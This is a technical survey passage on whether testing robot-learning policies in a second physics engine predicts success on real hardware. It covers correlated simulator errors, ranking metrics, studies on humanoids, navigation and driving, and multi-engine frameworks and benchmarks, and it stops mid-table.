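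In the 2018 comparison by Collins and colleagues, two engines produced the same error. A real robot arm pushed a 7.5-centimetre plastic cube 9.8 centimetres along a table, and the cube hardly rotated. The cube moved 11.4 centimetres in MuJoCo and 8.7 centimetres in V-REP, which was running Bullet 2.83. These were the closest simulated distances to the real one, but in both engines the cube tipped over by 90 degrees. A policy that used this push to turn the cube onto its side would have passed in both engines and failed on the table. The contact models may not be the cause, because every simulation used the manufacturer's model of the arm and mostly default settings. In PyBullet, which also uses Bullet, the gripper passed over the cube without touching it.

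These results apply to the versions tested. Acosta and colleagues left out Isaac Gym because they could not adjust its contact softness at the time, which made it quite inaccurate on their data. More recently, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton in *GAUGE*. For rigid bodies, these ran PhysX, Genesis's own solver and MuJoCo, respectively. They recorded 20 real trials of each task with motion capture, entered measured properties such as mass and friction, and left the other settings at their defaults. The table gives each engine's error as a multiple of the typical difference between one real trial and the average of all 20.

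| Task | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube on a turntable, one of three conditions | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.0 |
| Plastic wedge dropped into a groove | 1.5 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.6 | 22.5 | 22.7 |

Comparing Isaac Sim with Newton on the turntable would reveal a problem. The bouncing ball is more worrying because all three engines are far off. Genesis and Newton also scored almost the same on a second measure, which allows for differences in timing (14.6 and 14.9, against 5.6 for Isaac Sim). Errors of equal size can still be in different directions, but these scores are consistent with the two engines' similar solvers producing similar bounces.

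Wang and colleagues also tested Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging metal balls. The last real ball left with 93% of the incoming ball's momentum. Isaac Sim gave about a fifth of the real figure and the Newton engine about a quarter, while Genesis produced no valid result. But the simulations may have used the wrong coefficient of restitution, which is the ratio of the balls' speed apart after a collision to their speed together before it. The text prompt written for video-generating models gives a coefficient of 0.20 for the same scene. At that value, a collision between equal balls passes on (1 + 0.20)/2, or 60%, of the speed, and four in a row pass on 0.6⁴, or 13%. Passing on 93% would take a coefficient of about 0.96. If both simulations used 0.20, much of this failure came from the description rather than the contact solvers.

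Yang and colleagues distinguish agreement with real recordings from agreement between engines. They fitted object parameters in MuJoCo for five recorded tasks, then moved them to Newton's version of MuJoCo and to PhysX. They count only PhysX as a different contact model. After they adapted its contact and damping settings, PhysX reproduced three of the recorded tasks. They had no measurements of the real contact forces, so two engines could still produce the right motion with the wrong forces.

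### How much a second pass adds

Call a policy bad if it would fail on the robot. Suppose engine A wrongly passes a bad policy with probability a, and engine B with probability b. If the two errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both pass a bad policy) = ab + ρ √( a(1 − a) b(1 − b) ).

With no correlation, this equals ab. The results below are for 1,000 policies, half of them bad, where every good policy passes and a and b are both 0.2.

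| Test | Good policies that pass | Bad policies that pass | Chance that a passing policy is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engine | 500 | 100 | 17% |
| Two engines, independent errors | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Two engines, correlation 0.6 | 500 | 68 | 12% |

If the two engines' errors are independent, engine B stops 80 of the 100 bad policies that engine A let through, but it stops only 32 if their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

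Adding more engines may not help much. A correlation of 0.6 could arise if 13% of bad policies pass in every engine because they benefit from an approximation all the engines share, while each of the other bad policies has an independent 8% chance of passing in any one engine. In that case, a third engine would lower the chance that a passing policy is bad only from 12.0% to 11.6%, and adding more engines could never bring it below 11.5%. Checking the shared approximation against the robot would be a much better use of the team's time.

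The example also treats both engines as tests, but policies are normally trained to succeed in engine A, so nearly all candidates pass there, good or bad. When a is 1, the formula reduces to b, and all the useful information comes from engine B. Training can also raise b, because it rewards a policy for exploiting anything that works in engine A, including errors that engine B shares.

### Programs that failed together

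Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides the output. Some supporters also proposed testing two versions on many cases and accepting the output whenever they agreed, which is close to the reasoning behind cross-engine validation. Both uses depend on the programs failing independently.

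Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. Programs had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

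Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

In one pair of programs from different universities, one program failed on 323 cases and the other failed on 936, including all 323. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared 0.3 cases on average. The correlation between their failures works out to 0.59, close to the value in the example above. However, this was the highest of any pair from different universities, and many pairs shared no failures.

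The shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. They warned that the result came from one problem and might not extend to others. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it.

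In cross-engine validation, each engine corresponds to one of the programs and each policy to a test case. The analogy holds in that people working separately can make the same errors where a problem is hard for everyone. For engines, impacts with friction on edges and corners may be one such problem. Physics engines are probably less independent than the students' programs, because their developers read the same papers and sometimes reuse code. Training also searches for behaviour that scores well in an engine, while the radar cases were random, so the programs' low failure rates don't indicate how often engines wrongly pass a policy.

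Many of the approximations that engines share are deliberate and documented, so in this respect they are easier to deal with than the students' mistakes, which were unknown until the tests found them. A team can list the approximations its task depends on and measure each one before trusting a passing result.

It is hard to establish whether two engines' errors are correlated. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software. At the much higher rates in the example, an experiment could test the assumption. Of 100 policies that fail on the robot, about 4 would pass in both engines if the errors were independent, and about 14 if the correlation were 0.6. But someone would have to run all 100 on the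 robot to know that they fail.

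## How well a pass predicts success on the robot

Someone who says that cross-engine validation predicts hardware results may mean any of three things, and each needs different data from the robot.

| Claim | Robot trials needed |
|---|---|
| A policy that passes is more likely to work on the robot | Policies that passed and policies that failed |
| Test scores put policies in the same order as the robot would | Several policies, with enough runs of each to tell them apart |
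| A test score matches the success rate on the robot | The policy in question, in the same situations as in the test engine |

A test engine can predict one aspect of performance on the robot and miss others. Suppose three policies score 95%, 85% and 75% in the test engine and succeed 70%, 60% and 50% of the time on the robot. The engine ranks them correctly, but every score is 25 percentage points too high. Another engine might reliably separate policies that walk from policies that fall, yet rank the walking policies no better than chance.

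### Whether a pass makes success more likely

Isaac Lab's documentation calls sim-to-sim transfer an essential step before deployment and says that policies that pass are "much more likely to succeed on real robots". The page gives no data or source for this, and a limited search found no supporting data. The claim is plausible, but the documentation doesn't say what it is comparing these policies with.

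In an invented example, 50 of 100 candidate policies would work on the robot. The test passes 45 of those 50 and 30 of the 50 that would fail. Of the 75 policies that pass, 60% work, compared with 50% of all candidates and 20% of the 25 rejected. A passing policy is therefore three times as likely to work as a rejected one, but only 1.2 times as likely as a candidate picked at random.

A team that runs only the passing policies on the robot sees 45 successes out of 75, or 60%. A harsher test that passed 9 good policies and 6 bad ones would give the same rate, but it would have rejected 41 working policies instead of 5. The team can't tell from the success rate how many working policies a test rejected. Digit's week outdoors without a fall doesn't show this either, because it involved only policies that had passed the filter.

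To measure how well a pass predicts success, the team should also run some of the rejected policies on the robot, on a slack safety line and under the same conditions as the policies that passed. A handful is not enough. If 8 of 10 passing policies and 4 of 10 rejected ones work, a difference at least that large would occur by chance 17% of the time (Fisher's exact test). With 20 of 25 and 10 of 25, the probability is about 1%. The team should pick the rejected policies at random, because almost any test will look good if the rejected policies obviously can't walk.

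### Measures of agreement

To find out whether a simulator ranks policies correctly, researchers compare each policy's score in simulation, Sᵢ, with its score on the robot, Rᵢ. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √( Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² ),

where S̄ and R̄ are the averages. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship and −1 if they lie on a falling line. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, use this number under the name sim-versus-real correlation coefficient.

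The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores. If no two policies tie, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of policies and dᵢ is the difference between policy i's two ranks.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out weaknesses in both. Pearson's r falls if the relationship is curved, even when the order is perfect, and it can change a lot with small measurement errors if the policies are about equally good. Spearman's ρ counts every swap in the order alike, whether the policies differ by 1 point or 50. They therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

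MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ.

Here vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator ranks policies i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real success rate among its misordered pairs, then averages these differences over all policies, so a lower value is better.

Suppose four policies succeed on the robot 90%, 85%, 50% and 20% of the time. One simulator swaps the best two in its ranking, and another swaps the middle two. Both have a ρ of 0.8, but the MMRV is 0.025 for the first and 0.175 for the second, because the best two policies differ by only 5 points on the robot and the middle two differ by 35. Adding 20 points to every simulated score would change neither measure, so even a perfect value doesn't show that a simulator predicts success rates.

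### Ranking humanoid policies with a second engine

*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) is the most direct test of whether policies rank in the same order in a second simulator as on the robot. A training run produces many saved policies, and once the reward levels off, the training curve gives little help in choosing among them. Khor and Weng trained walking policies for the Unitree G1 in Isaac Gym with two random seeds, scored a selection of them in MuJoCo, and compared the resulting order with laboratory trials on a real G1.

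In the undisturbed test, 13 policies stepped in place. In the disturbed test, five other policies crossed soft, slippery ground made of foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The MuJoCo version of this test applied forces of up to 20 newtons to the robot's ankles and feet instead of reproducing the ground.

The score was the average reward, not a success rate. The full reward covered the torso's tilt and rotation, joint positions and speeds, hip angles and staying up. Khor and Weng left out the pelvis's position and speed, which the real robot can't measure directly. A second version of the reward kept only the torso's tilt and rotation, to measure stability. The table gives the Spearman correlation with the robot's ranking.

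| Robot test | Policies | Reward | Plain MuJoCo score | Best worst-case estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping in place | 13 | Full | Below 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Uneven ground | 5 | Full | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Uneven ground | 5 | Stability only | −0.3 | 0.9 |

For stepping in place, the training reward from Isaac Gym correlated negatively with the policies' ranking on the robot, so the MuJoCo score was at least a better guide than the training reward. A harsher MuJoCo test, in which a second network learned to push each robot off balance, ranked the policies slightly less accurately than the plain test.

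These samples are small. With 13 policies, a correlation of 0.25 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.7. With five policies, a random order has a 1 in 120 chance of matching perfectly and about a 1 in 3 chance of giving a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The stability ranking was no better than guessing, but there is no good evidence that it was worse.

The two results on uneven ground are the most useful for practitioners because they come from the same five policies. Changing only the reward took the ranking from perfect to useless, possibly because joint positions and speeds depend heavily on the policy's own commands, while torso motion depends more on what happens under the feet. A good ranking on one measure does not guarantee a good ranking on another, so a team that cares about falls should check the ranking on falls.

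The saved policies were also hard to rank because training had already made them similar. MuJoCo might do much better at separating a good policy from a poor one. The other hardware evidence on ranking with a second engine is even more limited. Wu and colleagues' four quadruped policies ranked in the same order as in MuJoCo in one robot test but not in another.

#### What the worst-case estimate adds

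Khor and Weng's own method replaces the average reward in MuJoCo with the lowest average possible if the robot spent its time in a somewhat different mix of states. Let q(s) be the share of time the policy spent in state s in MuJoCo and ψ(s) the reward there. The method finds new shares w(s) that minimize

Σ ψ(s) w(s), with Σ w(s) = 1 and Σ w(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k.

No share can be negative, and k limits how much the mix can change. Counting only the worst fraction α of the recorded states requires a k of 1/α − 1. A k of 2.5 is enough to ignore all but the worst 29% of the states, and a k of 6 all but the worst 14%. Consistently decent policies move up the ranking relative to policies that alternate between excellent and terrible.

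This raised the correlation for stepping in place to at most 0.55, with k set to 2.5. On the stability reward, a k of 6 raised it from −0.3 to 0.9 using the disturbed MuJoCo runs and to 0.3 using the undisturbed ones. But a correlation of 0.55 across 13 policies is only borderline evidence, and Khor and Weng found the best k by comparing results with the robot rankings that the method is supposed to predict. A team using the method would have to choose k before seeing any hardware results.

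They also present a proof that the worst-case estimate ranks policies at least as well as the plain average for any k. This can't be true in general. Suppose policy A earns a reward of 0.9 for 80% of the time and 0.2 otherwise, averaging 0.76, while policy B always earns 0.7. With a k of 4, the estimate can count only A's bad moments, so A drops to 0.2 and B ranks first. If the robot behaves exactly as MuJoCo does, A is better on average, so the plain average ranks them correctly. The proof wrongly assumes that reweighting always makes the reward less variable. If bad moments are rare, giving them more weight makes the reward more variable. The method may still be a useful rule of thumb for teams that prefer consistent policies.

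### How much calibration matters within one simulator

Changing a simulator's settings can make its policy rankings much more accurate, even with the same engine. Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation policies on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a laboratory with three layouts of cardboard obstacles. They scanned each layout into the Habitat simulator and ran the same 405 trips in simulation and in reality, which took about 40 hours of robot time.

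Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.18. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, while the real robot stopped. The policies had learned to exploit this sliding to cut corners through obstacles.

Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of two settings, sliding and motor noise. Switching both off raised the correlation for success to 0.844. On a second score, which also rewards short routes, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs of policies fell from nine to five out of 36. They chose the settings and calculated these correlations using the same nine policies and robot trials, so the correlations would probably be somewhat lower for new policies.

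Testing in a second simulator might well not have exposed this exploit. According to Kadian and colleagues, sliding along walls was also a common approximation in other navigation simulators, including Gibson, AI2-THOR and DeepMind Lab.

Almost every policy scored near-perfectly in simulation, so the scores couldn't be used to rank them. The same would apply to most of the cross-engine tests in *UniLab*, where success stayed at 100% for walking, dancing and the wall flip.

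Li and colleagues obtained much better rankings for robot arms with SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real laboratory set-ups. They fitted the simulated arm's controller to recorded motion and matched the simulated images to real photographs. For six policies and three tasks on Google's robot, the average Pearson correlation was 0.924 and the MMRV 0.056. Randomizing the scene's appearance instead of matching it worsened these figures to 0.778 and 0.143. On a can-grasping task, two less accurate sets of stiffness and damping values for the controller also raised the MMRV, from 0.031 to 0.070 and 0.100.

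These results are evidence that a simulator can rank policies well, but not that a second engine catches dependence on the first. The policies were trained on real robot data, so they had no training engine to depend on. Li and colleagues also report that they could reproduce the approach in Isaac Sim, but Isaac Sim uses the same physics engine, PhysX, as SAPIEN, the simulator SIMPLER runs on. Ranking was also easier here than for Khor and Weng, because the six policies included one from the very beginning of its training and one that was fully trained.

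More recent studies have found both good and poor agreement. *H2RBench* (2026), which covers four ways of training robots from human demonstrations, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.971 and a rank correlation of 0.940 for policies trained on robot data alone. These figures cover four tasks and probably pool the results. If so, some of the correlation may only show that easy tasks are easy both in simulation and in reality, which doesn't help anyone choose a method. According to *Physical AI*, even a video-generating model with no physics engine reached a correlation of 0.78 on one set of tabletop tasks.

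*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) used Isaac Lab as a baseline for its own simulator. The correlation between Isaac Lab and real-robot results was 0.649 for pushing a T-shaped block and 0.237 for routing a rope, which is soft and hard to model with rigid-body simulation. In the paper's own simulator, as on the real robot, one policy for packing toys was best after 5,000 training iterations and much worse by 7,000. MuJoCo was a poor guide to this kind of choice between saved policies in Khor and Weng's undisturbed test. The paper's simulator and Isaac Lab differ in both physics and rendering, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the physics engine.

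### Two driving simulators

Two studies of automated driving compare simulators that differ in their vehicle physics, but neither includes a real car.

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. In each of two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, a search algorithm produced 400 scenarios with a collision or near miss. The system failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios.

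Borg and colleagues then ran each set in the other simulator. Only 78 of PreScan's 229 failures (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC, but 212 of Pro-SiVIC's 236 (90%) recurred in PreScan. Of the 151 PreScan failures that did not recur, 106 no longer involved even a near miss, and in the other 45 the system detected the pedestrian. Differences in how the car and pedestrian moved and in the simulated sensors could both have contributed. The only failure pattern common to both simulators was poor performance at 72 kilometres per hour and above.

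Comparing the simulators in only one direction would have suggested either that they mostly agree or that they mostly disagree, depending on the direction. Without tests on a real car, we can't tell which simulator was right about the failures that disappeared in the other. Some of those failures may depend on quirks of PreScan, because an algorithm that searches a simulator for failures can find its artifacts, just as training to maximize reward does.

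Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, combined two simulators to predict where a lane-keeping network would drive off the road. BeamNG models a car as masses joined by springs, while Udacity's simulator uses rigid bodies in PhysX. They grouped the test roads by number of bends and sharpness of curve, then multiplied the two simulators' failure rates for each group. The combined rate is high only if the car often fails in both. They compared the predictions with results from a third simulator, which models a real 1:16-scale car. The table shows the Pearson correlations for three networks, each trained once on ordinary simulated images and once on images altered to look real.

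| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Dave-2, altered | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur, altered | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch, altered | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The combination beat both simulators in four of the six cases but did worse than both in one. It averaged 0.55, compared with 0.54 for BeamNG and 0.47 for Udacity. Combining simulators mostly protects against having picked the weaker one, as it did when PolySim trained policies in several engines. When Biagiola and colleagues used the car's distance from the centre of the lane instead of its failure rate, the combination correlated less well than BeamNG in all six cases.

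These numbers measure how well the simulators predict which roads are difficult for a given network, not which network is best. The networks had also trained on images from all three simulators, so none was held out.

The multiplication rule would be a poor choice for protecting a robot because it reports only failures that both simulators predict. This saves time on the test track, but a team that wants to avoid damage should hold back any policy that fails in either engine, even though this will cause more false alarms.

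### Estimating the real success rate

A simulator can rank policies well but give success rates that are far off. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) ran the same manipulation episodes in simulation and on a real robot arm. It reports that comparisons between policies carried over to the robot, but every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 56% to 91% of episodes, depending on the policy. In 57 episodes the policy succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 it succeeded only on the robot.

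Some of the causes are unrelated to the contact solver. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm could knock it out of place, and many of the larger objects were smaller in simulation than in reality. A second engine with the same object models would share these errors, much as three engines shared errors on Acosta and colleagues' cube tosses.

A few real trials can correct the bias. The method in Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, runs n episodes both on the robot and in simulation, plus a much larger number N in simulation only. In its simpler form, the estimate of the real success rate is

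(1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ),

where f is the simulated result and Y the real one, each 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The first term is the success rate in the simulation-only episodes, and the second is the average error in the paired ones.

For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 84% of 1,000 simulated episodes. In 30 paired episodes, it succeeds 24 times in simulation (80%) and 18 times on the robot (60%). Subtracting this 20-point difference from 84% gives an estimated success rate of 64% on the robot.

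The precision of this estimate depends on how well the simulator predicts individual episodes. If six episodes succeed in simulation but fail on the robot, and the rest match, the differences Yᵢ − fᵢ have a variance of 0.16. The robot's results alone have a variance of 0.24, so using the simulations gives the same precision with about a third fewer hardware trials. But if eight episodes succeed only in simulation and two succeed only on the robot, the correction is still −20 points while the variance rises to 0.29. The team would then get a more precise estimate from the robot trials alone.

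Badithela and colleagues saved 20% to 25% of the hardware trials in their experiments, but they also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. *Physical AI* notes that such a correction holds only for the policies and conditions used to measure it. A team that retrains its policy needs new paired trials.

Badithela and colleagues compare one simulator with the robot, but a team with two engines could apply the method to both. The team would run the 30 robot episodes once and repeat them in the training engine and the test engine, which takes no extra robot time. If the differences between the robot and simulator results vary less for the test engine, that engine better predicts that policy's behavior on the robot.

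## Adoption in robotics tools, papers and benchmarks

Teams that train walking robots now routinely run their policies in a second simulator, although there is little evidence that passing this test predicts success on hardware. Most benchmarks for robot arms are each built around a single engine.

### Walking robots

The usual path for a walking policy is to train in one of NVIDIA's simulators, test in MuJoCo and then move to the robot. *Humanoid-Gym* packaged this path as open-source software in 2024. Gu and colleagues wanted to combine the speed of Isaac Gym with the accuracy of MuJoCo, which was slower because it ran on CPUs. They supplied two MuJoCo terrains, a flat one like the training ground and an uneven one much harder than anything in training. They report that their policies crossed both, but give no success rates. They also suggest that researchers without a robot can validate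 policies this way. MuJoCo's accuracy matters more in that case than when it is used to filter policies before a hardware trial, because no trial follows to catch a policy that passes in simulation but would fail on a robot.

Later papers adopted both the workflow and the reason given for it. Bethala and colleagues describe MuJoCo as "known for its accurate physical dynamics", citing Gu and colleagues, who use the same words. But Gu and colleagues had calibrated MuJoCo to RobotEra's humanoids, whereas Bethala and colleagues used a Unitree G1.

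The test has also reached hobbyists and students. Berkeley Humanoid Lite's *Sim2sim Validation*, part of the instructions for building a 3D-printed humanoid, has the user run the policy in MuJoCo after training, before loading it onto the robot's on-board computer. The user steers the simulated robot with a gamepad, and the policy exchanges network messages with the simulation much as it would with the real robot, so the run exercises the command and messaging code as well as the physics. The instructions don't specify a number of trials or a standard for passing, so the user has to judge by watching.

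A newer tool keeps the name but not the second engine. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, describe a library that trains humanoids on graphics processors with MuJoCo Warp. Their policies go through three checks before hardware:

1. A script confirms that the exported policy receives the same observations and produces the same actions as in training.
2. The policy runs in ordinary MuJoCo.
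3. In the step they call sim-to-sim, the controller and the simulated robot run as separate programs connected by the real robot's communication software, so the controller has to act on slightly old readings.

MuJoCo is the only physics engine named for these steps. The checks can catch a faulty export or a policy that can't tolerate delay, but not a policy that depends on MuJoCo's contact model. So "sim-to-sim" in a paper doesn't necessarily mean that the physics engine changed.

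### Wheeled robots

Teams working on wheeled robots often use a second simulator for a different reason. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning*, Salimpour, Peña-Queralta and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in Isaac Sim to drive to a target while avoiding obstacles, tested it in Gazebo, and then ran it on a TurtleBot 4 Lite. They chose Gazebo because it connects directly to ROS 2, the software framework that also runs on the robot. Gazebo also let them compare the policy with Nav2, the standard ROS 2 navigation system.

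The physics engine matters less here than for a walking robot because the policy reads distances from a laser scanner and sets a forward speed and a turning rate to avoid collisions. "Tested in Gazebo" also does not identify the engine, since *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) lists ODE, DART, Bullet and Simbody as Gazebo's engines.

In Gazebo, a policy with a memory of earlier readings kept avoiding a box that moved across the robot's path at 0.1 to 0.3 metres per second, over ten runs of the same route. The real robot then reached its target in 35 of 40 trials among stationary obstacles, but Salimpour and colleagues report that it was less robust when people walked in front of it, and they had to adjust how the policy sampled the laser readings. More varied obstacles in Gazebo might have revealed this problem, while testing in a different physics engine would have been unlikely to.

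### Frameworks with several engines

Several frameworks let users change the simulator without rewriting the task.

| Framework | Simulators or engines |
|---|---|
| HumanoidVerse | Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim, Genesis |
| ProtoMotions | Isaac Gym, Isaac Lab, Genesis, Newton |
| RoboVerse, through its MetaSim layer | Isaac Sim, Isaac Gym, MuJoCo, SAPIEN 2 and 3, Genesis, PyBullet, Newton |
| Isaac Lab 3.0 | PhysX, Newton |

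HumanoidVerse separates the simulator, the task and the learning algorithm so that users can replace one without changing the others. Two of its three simulators use PhysX, so only switching to or from Genesis changes the type of contact solver. Its developers also publish a comparison with other frameworks that lists multi-simulator support and sim-to-sim testing as separate features. Of these, they credit *Humanoid-Gym* with only sim-to-sim testing and ProtoMotions with only multi-simulator support.

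RoboVerse offers the widest choice of simulators. According to its *Cross-Simulator Support*, a user can switch between them by editing one setting. Its *Humanoid Locomotion* instructions explain how to train a G1 policy in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim or MuJoCo and then evaluate it in another of the three. The evaluation script runs for a million steps and, in the examples, simulates one robot. The test is narrow because the velocity commands are fixed, so the robot never has to respond to a new one. The instructions include no step for comparing results from the two engines.

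Switching engines in a configuration file can also change the simulation time step. RoboVerse's *Support Matrix* lists a default of 1/60 of a second for Isaac Sim, Isaac Gym and Newton, 1/240 for PyBullet and 1/500 for MuJoCo. If a task doesn't set its own time step, the policy can therefore run at a different rate after the switch.

According to the matrix, MetaSim can also pass joint stiffness and damping to three of seven simulators. It can pass the joint speed limit, the torque limit and the cap on separation speed to only one simulator each. Differences in these settings can decide whether a policy passes, as happened with the TIAGo arm and the can in the basket. Users of the other simulators have to check these values outside the shared configuration, so the parity tests are still necessary.

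Isaac Lab began supporting several physics engines only recently. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Using Alternative Physics Engines in Isaac Sim 4.5.0*, a user asked about replacing PhysX with MuJoCo and was told that NVIDIA didn't support it. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) announces that researchers using Isaac Lab 3.0 can switch between PhysX and Newton's solvers. This option and Isaac Lab's script for reordering the joints make a test in a second engine much easier to set up than it was for Gu and colleagues.

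Docca presents the new option as a way to train faster and simulate cables and cloth, and does not mention using one engine to check the other. Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton reportedly reaches up to 2.5 times the training throughput of Isaac Lab 2.3 with PhysX, but the Isaac Lab version changed too, so the change of engine may account for only part of the gain.

All four frameworks are designed to let users switch physics engines. *PolySim* and *UniLab* include tables of policies tested across engines, but these are research results, not reports that the tools generate for every user. A framework that can already run two engines would need fairly little extra code to run matched episodes in both and report the difference.

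### Benchmarks

Most well-known benchmarks for robot arms use one engine.

| Benchmark | Physics engine |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | MuJoCo |
| RoboCasa | MuJoCo |
| robosuite | MuJoCo |
| ManiSkill | PhysX |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | PhysX |
| RoboDojo | PhysX |
| RoboVerse | The user's choice |

*RoboDojo* (2026) builds on Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab and pairs simulated evaluation with trials on real robots. These trials check the simulated results better than a second engine would, but they require robots and people to operate them.

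The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists CortexBench and RoboHive as collections that use several simulators. It notes that some collections combine existing benchmarks that each keep their own simulator, whereas RoboHive and RoboVerse give users one interface to all of them. A collection that runs its kitchen tasks in one engine and its walking tasks in another does not compare the two engines.

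Docca reports that GR00T 2, NVIDIA's model for controlling robots, ranks among the top three on RoboCasa365, RoboLab, RoboDojo and MolmoSpaces. These include both MuJoCo and PhysX benchmarks, so the model has done well in more than one engine. But the benchmarks also differ in their robots, objects and tasks, so nobody can tell from the scores how much the engine affected any of them.

It is unclear whether any leaderboard or competition requires a result from a second engine. One reason to require it is that false contacts in RoboTwin's version of PhysX changed the policies' ranking as well as their scores.

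### What keeps a task in one engine

A kitchen task is harder to move to a second simulator than a walking policy. The walking policy needs a robot, a floor and joint readings, while the kitchen task also needs hinged cupboards, dozens of objects, cameras and a definition of success, all made for one simulator. *A Survey* (2025), which covers simulators used in robot learning, describes SAPIEN as "tightly coupled" with ManiSkill.

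Objects take the most work to port to a second engine. Each one needs a collision shape, a mass and friction values that behave similarly there, and hinges and drawers need as much care as robot joints. Checking a benchmark's 500 objects at ten minutes each would take one person about two working weeks.

A policy that uses cameras can fail in a second simulator because it renders images differently. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, which NVIDIA published about its own product, lists ray tracing as a feature of Isaac Sim but not of MuJoCo or PyBullet. A policy trained on ray-traced images could fail in MuJoCo because a cup looks different, even if the contact forces are identical. Copying the position of every body from the test engine into the original renderer at each frame changes the physics but keeps the images. The user in the forum thread also asked about keeping Isaac Sim's rendering without its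 physics, which was not possible at the time. Isaac Lab 3.0 lets users choose both the physics engine and the renderer, so it may now allow this kind of test.

Success checks can depend on how the engine handles contact. Suppose a stack of five cubes counts as complete if the top cube is within 1 millimetre of its expected height. If each cube sinks 0.3 millimetres into its support in the test engine, the top cube ends up 1.5 millimetres too low and a correctly built stack fails.

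Al-Hafez and colleagues rebuilt tasks from two other libraries and wanted to confirm that only the implementation differed. They fed recorded physics results from the original tasks into their own code, which reproduced every observation, reward and termination to within rounding error. A team could use the same method to catch mistakes in porting a success check before running the policy. If the ported check matches the original's results on the original recordings but rejects good stacks in the new engine, the team needs to change its tolerance rather than its code.

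Demonstrations are harder to move between engines. Recorded actions tend to go off course when replayed in a different engine, as they do in any long replay. Replaying the recorded positions instead always looks right, but it can show an object moving in a way that the second engine would never produce. Keeping only the demonstrations that still succeed would leave out the situations in which the engines disagree most. These problems don't prevent a team from testing a frozen policy, which needs no new demonstrations, but they matter for a benchmark intended to support training in both engines.

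Software requirements can also make it hard to use a second simulator. RoboVerse's installation table lists Python 3.6 to 3.8 for Isaac Gym, 3.9 to 3.13 for MuJoCo and only 3.11 for Isaac Sim 5.0. Someone following that table can't install Isaac Gym and MuJoCo, the most common pair of simulators for walking robots, in the same Python environment. RoboVerse's *Prerequisites* advises beginners to keep each simulator in its own environment. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) adds that Isaac needs powerful hardware and closely matched software versions. These problems are tedious, but an engineer can usually solve them in a day or two, whereas dealing with 500 objects takes longer.

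### Whether GPU MuJoCo makes the second engine unnecessary

Gu and colleagues used two engines partly because the one they trusted was too slow for training. Speed measurements by Al-Hafez and colleagues show how much this has changed. They simulated a G1 whose body parts could all collide with one another, using a walking task from mjlab, another library built on MuJoCo Warp.

| Version of MuJoCo | Robots simulated at once | Steps per second |
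|---|---|---|
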